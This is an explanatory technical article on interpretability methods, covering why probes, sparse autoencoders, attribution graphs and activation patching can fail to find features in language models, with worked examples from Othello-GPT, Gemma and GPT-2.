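
A black disc that nobody touches stays black, but it switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. Suppose the network stores $o$ along one direction and $s_t$ along another. Any linear readout of the two has the form

$$f(o, s_t) = a\,o + b\,s_t + k$$

To report colour, $f$ must be positive for black discs, where $o$ and $s_t$ have the same sign, and negative for white ones, where the signs differ. But the two black cases and the two white cases have the same sum:

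$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = 2k = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1)$$

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, so no choice of $a$, $b$ and $k$ works. A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(o + s_t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-o - s_t) - 1$$

The nonlinear probes could therefore have succeeded by multiplying two linear features together. A linear colour probe should also work if the researcher trains it only on positions with Black to move, because colour and ownership are then the same thing.

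The 75 per cent accuracy also fits this account. Roughly 47 per cent of squares are empty, and a linear probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. If it classifies those correctly and performs at chance on the colour of the other 53 per cent, its accuracy is about 73 per cent, close to what the linear probes reached on both the trained and the random network.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the network without gradient descent, by adding the probe's direction to the activations at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they pushed the activations towards "mine". This produced an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. When they erased a disc by pushing towards "empty", the average was 0.02. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's past moves, or only to the opponent's, as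 one would expect of a network that tracks ownership.

The correction took little time once someone had guessed the right variable. In an earlier write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda says the core results took about 20 hours of work.

### Later checks on the Othello result

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and got nearly the same results. Their linear probes reached 76 per cent accuracy for colour and 99.5 per cent for ownership. Their one-layer network also encoded ownership, but editing that encoding didn't change the network's moves.

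Later work also suggests that the network computes with ownership. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with short logical rules about the latest move and which squares are mine, yours or empty. The rules explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. When they ablated the neurons that matched one pattern of discs, the network's ability to predict moves made legal by that pattern fell roughly five to ten times as much as it did for control patterns. The network did not lose this ability entirely, which they take as a sign of other mechanisms.

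Nanda and colleagues had also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end of the game. Edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, so the network may combine that representation with shortcuts that don't need the whole board.

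Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that the earlier findings might be a product of probing itself, since probes can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, fitted linear maps between the models' final-layer activations, and measured how well the mapped activations lined up. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy, even without matched positions to learn from, and consider this much stronger evidence for a board representation than the probes gave. That claim seems too strong, since models trained on the same games might align because they track the same statistics of move lists. The alignment also doesn't show whether the models encode colour or ownership, or whether they use either.

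Garg tested the original claim against a stricter baseline. A classifier received the history of each square (whether anyone had played there, which player, and how long ago) but did not compute which discs had changed colour. It was right 80 per cent of the time, so the network could improve on it by at most 20 percentage points by tracking captures.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
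|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear colour probe did worse than a classifier that ignores captures. That classifier used decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe, so the comparison isn't quite even, but a linear classifier given the same history still reached 0.76. The nonlinear probe's 0.45 probably understates what the network represents, because Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original study used. The formula would give about 0.93 at the 98.7 per cent accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report.

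The claims that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation still hold, but the claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear does not. The linear probe results correctly indicated that the model had no linear code for colour. The mistake was to infer from them that it had no linear code for the board.

### A probe that could not read the prompt

In the Othello case, a nonlinear probe's success showed that the information was there. When every probe fails, researchers need another way to check whether the probes could find anything. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of this problem.

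Sion asked whether a language model that chooses between two paths also represents the path it doesn't take. The model, Gemma-4-31B-it, read a description of a small maze with arbitrary place names and answered A or B. It answered correctly on 60 out of 60 short mazes and 48 out of 60 longer ones, which was accurate enough for the question to make sense. Three other models had failed this accuracy check.

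The probe had to pick the second place along the untaken path from six candidate names. It compared the activation $z$ just before the answer with a vector $e(c)$ for each name $c$, using two learned matrices $U$ and $V$:

$$s(c \mid z) = z^\top U V^\top e(c)$$

The vector $e(c)$ came from the model's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the model has read any context. Sion grouped the mazes in pairs that differed in the untaken path. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both mazes, so independent guessing would succeed $1/36$ of the time (about 0.028). The preregistered prediction was that the probe would beat four baselines on a sealed test set.

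The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's own choice scored 0.195. The prediction failed, and a reader could easily conclude that Gemma doesn't represent the untaken path.

Sion then tried the probe on easier targets, including the first place on the path that the model did choose. The prompt states these names, and a text-based control recovered them easily, but the probe was close to chance. Other linear probes on the same activations decoded which option the model had chosen (97 to 100 per cent accuracy) and the gap in reward between the options (about 93 per cent). The activations therefore contained information about the decision, but the probe couldn't link them to arbitrary names through context-free vectors.

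Sion therefore calls the result a failure of the measurement pipeline, not evidence that Gemma lacks the representation. The preregistered verdict stays negative, but it applies to the probe. The detection rate was close to the false-alarm rate, so by Bayes' rule the failed search should hardly have changed anyone's confidence that Gemma has the representation.

Repairing the probe created the opposite problem, because the new probe could succeed without any information about the untaken path. Sion replaced the context-free vectors with activations recorded where the model reads each name, and the score on pairs rose to about 0.69. Only two places lay at the second step, one on each path, so a control could identify the place on the chosen path and pick the other one. That control scored 0.818.

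### How to run a positive control

The next version of the experiment put two possible continuations on the untaken path, one leading to a reward and one to a dead end, and swapped them between paired mazes. Sion checked that the candidates' vectors were identical in both mazes, so they couldn't reveal the answer. This time the probe also had to pass a positive control by identifying the first place on the chosen path from twelve names with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

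The probe at first scored only 39.9 per cent on the control. Its score on the untaken path was 0.479, where guessing gives 0.5, and Sion recorded that result as inconclusive. Sion had chosen the layer poorly, using scores on the untaken path that were near chance. The probe also had too little training data, since its accuracy on the control was still rising as the number of training mazes grew. Sion then chose a layer using the control and trained the probe on 700 groups of related mazes, and the control score rose to 88.6 per cent on new mazes. A second control, the continuation of the chosen path, reached 75.6 per cent.

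The score on the untaken path meant little until then. It was 0.521, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.480 to 0.557, which is not detectably better than guessing.

The procedure carries over to other probes:

1. Check that the network can do the task.
2. Choose a property that the network must have access to and that resembles the target in kind. For a hidden place name, use another place name. A yes-or-no property such as the model's choice is too easy.
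3. Fix the passing score before looking at the target.
4. Use the same type of probe, the same activations and a similar amount of training data for the control and the target.
5. Choose the layer by the control's score, on examples kept apart from the final test.
6. If the control fails, record the search as inconclusive and repair the probe.
7. If it passes, compare the target's score with a floor that allows for guessing strategies.

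The last step revealed another error. Sion had first planned to count a pair as correct only if both answers were right, and assumed that guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. But the right answer switches within each pair, so a probe that also switches its guess gets both right half the time, even with no information about the maze. In a simulation of such a probe, the original rule produced a false discovery every time. Sion corrected the rule before collecting the data.

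Passing a control doesn't establish how often the probe would detect the target. The network had to represent the path it chose, and it may store the other path more faintly or in another form. The 0.521 result makes it unlikely that the untaken path was as easy to read as the chosen one at that layer and position. It is little evidence for or against a weak trace, and Sion estimated that a fresh test on 600 groups of mazes would have had only about a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. The result also depends on the order of the prompt. The probe reached 0.703 when the distinguishing rules came before the relevant place names, so that the names' own vectors could carry the information.

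A positive control also does not test whether the researcher is looking for the right variable. Linear probes on Othello-GPT would have passed one, because Nanda and colleagues could read whether a square was empty with 98.9 per cent accuracy partway through the first layer, but a linear probe for whether a piece was black or white would still have failed.

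## When a sparse autoencoder has no such feature

A researcher who looks for Texas with a sparse autoencoder searches a general-purpose dictionary for a latent that responds to texts about Texas. If there is none, the network may still represent Texas. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, traces such failures to the kind of representation the dictionary assumes or to the dictionary's constraints, training data or encoder.

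### What the training rewards

An autoencoder with ReLU latents turns an activation vector $h$ into latent strengths $z$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Each column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the dictionary. The loss is again reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$, averaged over many activations.

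Some variants replace the penalty with another way of keeping most latents at zero. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input, BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Researchers call the average number of active latents per input L0.

Nothing in this loss mentions the network's features. A feature gets a latent only if that is a cheap way to lower the loss. Take a feature with a direction of length 1, active on a share $p$ of inputs at strength $a$, and at right angles to everything else. Without a latent, it adds $p\,a^2$ to the average error. With one, the best strength for the latent is $a - \lambda/2$, because the penalty shrinks it a little, and the net saving is

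$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$$

A feature active on one token in 100,000 therefore reduces the loss by a thousandth as much as an equally strong feature active on one in 100. A dictionary with too few latents tends to leave out rare features and faint ones. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, a latent for the feature doesn't reduce the loss at all, even when there are latents to spare. A dictionary that is too small can also blend several correlated features into one latent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this hedging.

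More latents bring a different problem, *splitting*, in which several narrow latents divide up a broad feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that one autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B had no single latent for "starts with L". One latent responded to lowercase "l" and another to uppercase "L". A Texas feature could split in the same way into latents for Texan cities, politics and sport. A researcher who tested these latents one at a time would find that each one misses most texts about Texas.

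The network may also store a property as something other than a single direction. A latent varies only in strength along one direction, but a position on a circle, like the hour on a clock face, needs two coordinates. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) cites earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. An autoencoder can approximate a circle with many latents that each cover a short arc, but none of them would look like a latent for the whole property.

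The same training incentives apply to transcoders, which can also miss features for another reason. A transcoder is trained to reconstruct only an MLP's output, so a latent for a property that doesn't affect that output would not reduce its reconstruction error, even if attention heads use the property.

### Absorption

In the most misleading failure, which Chanin and colleagues call *absorption*, a latent appears to track a feature but does not activate on some inputs that contain it. They trained small autoencoders on artificial activations built from four orthogonal features. Feature 0 was active on 25 per cent of inputs and each of the others on 5 per cent. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. The team then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, as "Dallas" might occur only with "Texas". Latent 0 no longer activated when feature 1 was present, and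 latent 1 pointed along the sum of both features.

The sparsity penalty explains it. Latent 1 already signals that both features are present, so it can supply both directions by itself.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, one per feature | Active latents, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

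Their proof covers every degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the two feature directions. The encoder reads latent 0 along $f_0 - \delta f_1$ and latent 1 along $f_1$, and the decoder writes them along $f_0$ and $f_1 + \delta f_0$. If the input is $f_0 + f_1$, latent 0 has strength $1-\delta$, latent 1 has strength 1, and the reconstruction is exact:

$$(1-\delta)f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1$$

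The average penalty from the two latents is proportional to

$$p_{both}\,(2-\delta) + p_{alone}$$

where $p_{both}$ is the share of inputs with both features and $p_{alone}$ the share with feature 0 only. It falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so training favours full absorption. The proof does let the second direction grow to length $\sqrt 2$, and a longer direction needs less activity. An autoencoder that keeps every direction at length 1 would need latent 1 at strength 1.41 on the joint inputs. That is still cheaper than two latents at strength 1, so absorption pays there too, though by less.

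Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied from input to input, latent 0 stayed on for some joint inputs, but at 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption also doesn't require feature 1 to always come with feature 0. When it did so 95 per cent of the time, latent 0 still dropped to 0.67 on the joint inputs.

Absorption could invalidate a test of the two-step hypothesis. Suppose the network represents Texas whenever it represents Dallas. The dictionary might then contain a Texas latent that is active for Houston, Austin and the Alamo but inactive on the prompt about Dallas, because the Dallas latent already includes the Texas direction. A researcher who found the Texas latent inactive on this prompt would conclude that the network answers by lookup. Ablating the Dallas latent wouldn't distinguish the hypotheses, because it would remove Texas as well as Dallas, and both hypotheses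 predict that this would make the answer worse.

### First letters in Gemma

Chanin's team looked for absorption in a real model using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples followed by a new case such as "dog has the first letter:", a task the model does well. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word, then looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for this model.

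They scored probes and latents by *precision*, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and *recall*, the share of true cases on which it is active. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1. The autoencoders varied widely, but none matched the probes. Those with few active latents tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many had the reverse. How often a latent misses its feature therefore depends partly on a sparsity setting chosen before training.

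In layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and Gemma could give its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

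Ablating latent 1085 hurt Gemma's answer far more than ablating any other latent. The damage might have come from losing the meaning of "short" rather than its spelling. To check, the team removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. Gemma was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent labelled "starts with S" had not activated on the word.

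They then counted such cases, treating a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, no latent for its letter activated, and one other latent, aligned with the probe, had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including those they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose as dictionaries got wider or sparser. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents jointly absorb the letter. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then attention has moved the letter information to the final position and ablating latents at the word's position has little effect.

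### How many planted features dictionaries recover

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers measure detection rates on artificial activations built from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, with an average of 20 active per input. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input, so the wrong size or sparsity could not explain a failure.

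| Planted features | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally frequent | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| All equally frequent | TopK | | 99.9% |
| Some common, most rare | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7 to 9% |
| Some common, most rare | TopK | About 71% | 43% |

(A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone, which pushes general concepts into those latents.)

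When frequencies varied, almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A single detection rate for a dictionary is therefore misleading, because detection can be high for common features and near zero for rare ones. If a feature's detection rate is 0.09, a failed search would lower the researcher's confidence only from 70 to 69 per cent in the earlier example with Bayes' rule. At a rate of 0.43, confidence would fall to 58 per cent.

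In the varied setting, all four autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reveal the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an even clearer mismatch between reconstruction and feature recovery in Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one after another. As the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features worse.

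The benchmark SynthSAEBench plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It arranges 10,880 of them in hierarchies, makes some features correlated and others mutually exclusive, and gives them very unequal frequencies. The standard test uses only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably have fewer latents than the models have features. The best autoencoders, which were Matryoshka autoencoders, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so those features could be decoded linearly.

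The benchmark scores each latent against the planted feature it matches best, so the 0.88 measures how well the existing latents work. It leaves out features without a latent, so it is not a detection rate for features. With four times as many features as latents, at least three quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own.

The best design also differs between the two benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and measured how closely the nearest latent matched each planted feature. TopK scored highest, and Matryoshka, which had done best in the original study, scored lowest. They used a different score and different training settings from the original study, and such choices can greatly affect results. In an experiment described in Lamsiyah's survey, TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of 128 planted features with 20 active latents but 23.4 per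 cent with 50.

### How far planted features resemble real ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Every planted feature is a single direction, in line with the linear representation hypothesis, so an autoencoder that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real network. They also show that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the advantage of supervised probes and the trade-off between precision and recall.

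But synthetic data can be harder than real data in some ways and easier in others. Korznikov's team used independent features, and they argue that realistic correlations would only add to the difficulty. Their space was crowded, though, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with roughly one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. Nobody knows the right figure for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that they can't tell how many features to plant or how correlated to make them, and that real networks may contain structure that nobody has thought to model. In the Korznikov team's tests, TopK's large advantage on planted features disappeared on real activations.

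Planted features give good evidence about which kinds of feature a sparse autoencoder misses, and they show that it can score high on reconstruction while missing most of them. They don't give a detection rate that a researcher could use in Bayes' rule for a Texas feature in Gemma.

### Dictionaries with random parts

The true features in real activations are unknown, so researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect scores. Korznikov's team tested whether those scores differ between a trained dictionary and one with random parts. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with either the dictionary's directions or the encoder's weights frozen at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

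| BatchTopK autoencoder, layer 12 | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about Paris, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. One language model wrote descriptions of the latents, and another used those descriptions to predict when each latent would be active. Its predictions were correct 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one.

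The paper's conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong, because no single baseline did so on every measure. Across layers and models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its constraint left plenty of room to learn. If $r$ is the random start and $f$ a feature at right angles to it, the direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

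Korznikov's team tightened the constraint to 0.95, which limits that cosine to about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. The frozen directions, which training did not change, scored within 0.03 of fully trained ones on probing. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Good benchmark scores therefore don't show that a dictionary would detect a given feature, and a latent that seems to match Texas may be a false positive.

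### Missing boroughs and unexplained error

A model's behaviour can show that a dictionary is incomplete. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on their model Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude could list all the London boroughs and tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They also studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Engels and colleagues summarise the result as showing that dictionaries acquire latents for such things predictably, according to how often each one occurs.

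If Claude has a feature for every borough, the detection rate for boroughs was about 0.6, and a failed search should lower a researcher's confidence that a predicted feature exists from 70 per cent to about 50. But listing the boroughs doesn't prove that each has its own feature. Claude might represent an obscure borough as a combination of "place in London" and the letters of its name, in which case there was no single direction for the dictionary to learn.

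Whatever the latents miss ends up in the *reconstruction error*, $e = h - \hat h$, which some researchers call dark matter. Engels and colleagues studied it in autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma, with about 60 active latents, the unexplained share of the variance followed the curve

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. The curve gives 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million. If the trend continues, the error never falls below 18.6 per cent, however large the dictionary.

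They also found that a linear map from the original activation predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. They therefore divided the error into three parts.

- *Absent features* are those that a larger dictionary would learn. This part shrinks as dictionaries grow.
- *Linear error* is the rest of what the linear map predicts. On their projection, some of it remains at any size.
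- *Nonlinear error* is what the map can't predict. In this layer it stayed at about 12 per cent of the variance across dictionary sizes.

New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear part of the error had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than those trained on the linear part. This suggests that the nonlinear part holds fewer undiscovered linear features, but leaving it out still hurt the model's predictions in proportion to its size. If Texas is among the undiscovered linear features, a larger dictionary should find it, but more latents of the same kind may not help if Texas is stored in a form that produces nonlinear error.

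The error also affects experiments on the latents a dictionary does have. A researcher who edits a latent and passes the reconstruction to the next layer also removes $e$ and any feature in it. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding $e$ back, so that only the edited latent changes.

### Steps that attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues displayed Claude 3.5 Haiku's intermediate steps in *attribution graphs*, which show how latents influence one another and the output on a given prompt. They built the graphs from a replacement model in which transcoder latents stand in for the MLPs, and added *error nodes* to account for the differences between the replacement and the original. Researchers can see how much an error node contributes but not what it represents, so it may contain a step that seems to be missing. This could be why Lindsey and colleagues failed to find the rhyme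 words in about half of the poems.

The replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers. It copies their attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from every other, and treats them as fixed. A graph can therefore show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas".

This can make a used feature look unused. Suppose the network has a feature for "the question is about a place", and its only effect is to direct an attention head to the place name. The transcoder might have a good latent for this feature. But because the graph holds attention fixed, no arrow would lead from the latent to the answer, and a researcher could conclude that the answer doesn't depend on it. Swapping or ablating the latent in the real model, with attention free to change, would test that conclusion.

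### Checks before concluding that a feature is absent

Sparse autoencoders are still useful for finding features that nobody thought to look for, although interest in them has cooled in places and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave them lower priority in 2025. When a researcher already has a feature in mind, a supervised probe on the same activations works better. If the probe beats its baseline and the autoencoder has no matching latent, the autoencoder missed the feature.

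The probe can also show where the feature went. If $d_p$ is the probe's direction, its reading splits exactly into contributions from the latents, the constant term and the error:

$$h \cdot d_p = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot d_p) + b_{dec}\cdot d_p + e \cdot d_p$$

Chanin's team suggest testing for absorption in late layers, where their ablations stop working, by measuring how much each latent contributes to this reading. For Texas, the researcher would split the reading on the Dallas prompt itself, since a dictionary that reconstructs most text well can still reconstruct this prompt badly.

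| What the researcher sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Several latents together identify Texas texts, but none does alone | Splitting |
| The Texas latent is silent, and a latent for Dallas supplies much of the reading | Absorption |
| Most of the reading comes from the error | The dictionary has no latent for Texas |
| The linear probe fails, but a more flexible one succeeds | Texas may not be a single direction |
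| Every probe fails, though they pass a positive control | Texas may be absent at this layer and position |

Training another dictionary is a weaker check than it seems because its results aren't independent of the first dictionary's. Engels and colleagues found that large autoencoders mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. A larger dictionary may still include rarer features, but it is also more prone to absorption, so a smaller one is worth trying too. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random initializations can learn different features, so a latent missing from one may turn up in another.

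To measure the detection rate, researchers need features they know are present. They could add an artificial direction to the real activations, with the frequency and strength the probe suggests for Texas, then train a dictionary on the result and check whether it recovers the direction. To allow for absorption, some planted features should occur only when others do. This requires a new training run, which took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor for Korznikov's Gemma dictionaries.

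An easier substitute is to check how many other states have latents in the dictionary. Suppose probes find features for the other 49 states and the dictionary has latents for 44 of them. Its detection rate for states is then about 0.9, so the lack of a Texas latent should lower a 70 per cent confidence that the model has a Texas feature to about 20 per cent. If the dictionary has latents for only 29, the confidence should fall to about 50 per cent. The comparison is fair only if Texas occurs about as often as the other states and its feature is no more likely than theirs to be absorbed by latents for cities.

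## When removing or swapping a component changes nothing

An intervention can test whether part of a network matters even when no probe or dictionary has found a feature there. A researcher who has found no feature for Texas can still remove an attention head's output, or replace it with the head's output on another prompt, and check whether the network still answers "Austin". If the answer changes, the head contributes something to it, though the researcher doesn't yet know what. If the answer stays the same, the result is as ambiguous as a failed probe.

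### Three kinds of ablation

To ablate a head, researchers run the network on the Dallas prompt and replace the head's output with another value. The later layers then run as usual on the altered residual stream. The methods differ in which value they use.

*Zero ablation* replaces a head's output with zeros. A head may add nearly the same large vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on it, so zero ablation can remove this constant part along with any information about Dallas. *Mean ablation* uses the head's average output over many prompts, which keeps the constant part, but the head may never produce that average on a real input. *Resampling ablation* uses the head's actual output on another prompt. A single replacement can help or hurt by chance, so researchers average over several.

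All three methods remove everything the head contributes on this prompt. The answer might get worse because the network lost the state, or because it lost the information that the sentence is in English.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching is more selective because the researcher chooses what the two prompts have in common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations into this prompt from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the type of question, while copying them from an Italian translation changes only the language.

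Patching a component can have an effect only if the component carries a difference between the two prompts. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes both the city and the state, but replacing it with Houston changes only the city. With Houston, patching a component that carries only the state would have no effect, even if the network relies on that component.

Call the Dallas run clean and the Oakland run corrupted. A *restoring* patch copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, and tests whether that activation is enough to bring back "Austin". A *corrupting* patch copies in the other direction, and tests whether the network needs the original activation to keep answering "Austin". (Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising.) To put the results on one scale, researchers can compute

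$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is the same score from a different run. A suitable score is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", a logit being the network's raw score for a token. Suppose this difference is 6 on the clean run and −4 on the corrupted one. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

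| Activation patched | Restoring: score | Restoring: normalised | Corrupting: score | Corrupting: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream at the city, early layer | 6 | 1.0 | −4 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Head B | −4 | 0.0 | 6 | 1.0 |

A result of 1 means that the network behaves as it does on the clean prompt, and a result of 0 means that it behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt. "No effect" is therefore 0 for a restoring patch and 1 for a corrupting patch. Patching Head B has no effect in either direction. Restoring Head A raises the result from 0 to 0.5, but corrupting it lowers the result only from 1 to 0.8.

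A researcher who only counted correct answers would also see no effect from corrupting head A, because a score of 4 still favours "Austin". Measuring probabilities would hardly help, because if the two capitals were the only options, the probability of "Austin" would only fall from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent.

### Five readings of a null effect

Head B's null result has at least five possible explanations.

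| Why nothing changed | Test | Result that supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Another component backs it up | Corrupt the suspected backup as well, or hold later components at their original values | The answer now changes |
| The information is at another layer or position | Patch the whole residual stream at each layer and position in turn | A patch elsewhere changes the answer |
| The patch covered too few directions | Patch more directions, then the whole component | The larger patch changes the answer |
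| The metric is too coarse | Use the logit difference, and check that it responds when everything is patched | A small shift appears |
| The network doesn't use the component here | Run all the tests above, in both directions and on many prompts | Still no change, although the same method detects a component known to matter |

In these tests, a patch of any size can succeed for the wrong reason. A larger patch, for example, can succeed because it carries other information, such as the city along with the state. Holding later components fixed blocks a backup, but if head B works by passing Texas to a later head that looks up the capital, it also blocks that ordinary route and makes head B look unused.

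### AND and OR gates

A single patch can miss a component, depending on how that component combines with others. Suppose two heads each copy Texas from the city's position to the end of the prompt, and either copy is enough to produce "Austin". The heads act as an OR gate, so corrupting either one alone changes nothing because the other still supplies Texas. Corrupting both destroys the behaviour.

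In an AND gate, the behaviour needs both inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds only when both words are present. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output alone changes nothing, because "Peace" is still missing.

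| Patch | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A alone, or B alone | Nothing changes | The behaviour fails |
| Corrupt both | The behaviour fails | The behaviour fails |
| Restore A alone, or B alone | The behaviour returns | Nothing changes |
| Restore both | The behaviour returns | The behaviour returns |

Corrupting patches reveal both parts of an AND gate but neither part of an OR gate. Restoring patches do the reverse, so a researcher who patches in only one direction will miss one kind of gate. Restoring a component can also hide the role of the components that feed into it. If the researcher restores the neuron that detects "Nobel Peace", the model predicts "Prize" again without any patch to the head, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution.

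A double ablation shows how the two parts interact. Let $d$ be the share of the behaviour lost, and compute

$$I = d(A,B) - d(A) - d(B)$$

For the OR gate $I = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$, and for the AND gate $I = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. If A and B each contribute half of the behaviour independently, $I = 0$. The difficulty is knowing which pairs to try. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If three heads can each produce the behaviour alone, researchers have to test all three together to detect this.

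### Self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found OR-like behaviour in GPT-2 small while studying indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". They found heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output, which they called name movers. When they ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did the copying.

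Measuring such compensation requires two quantities. A component's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the right token's logit, leaving aside anything later components do with that output. The *total effect* is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it respond. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change and the change that the direct effect predicts:

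$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

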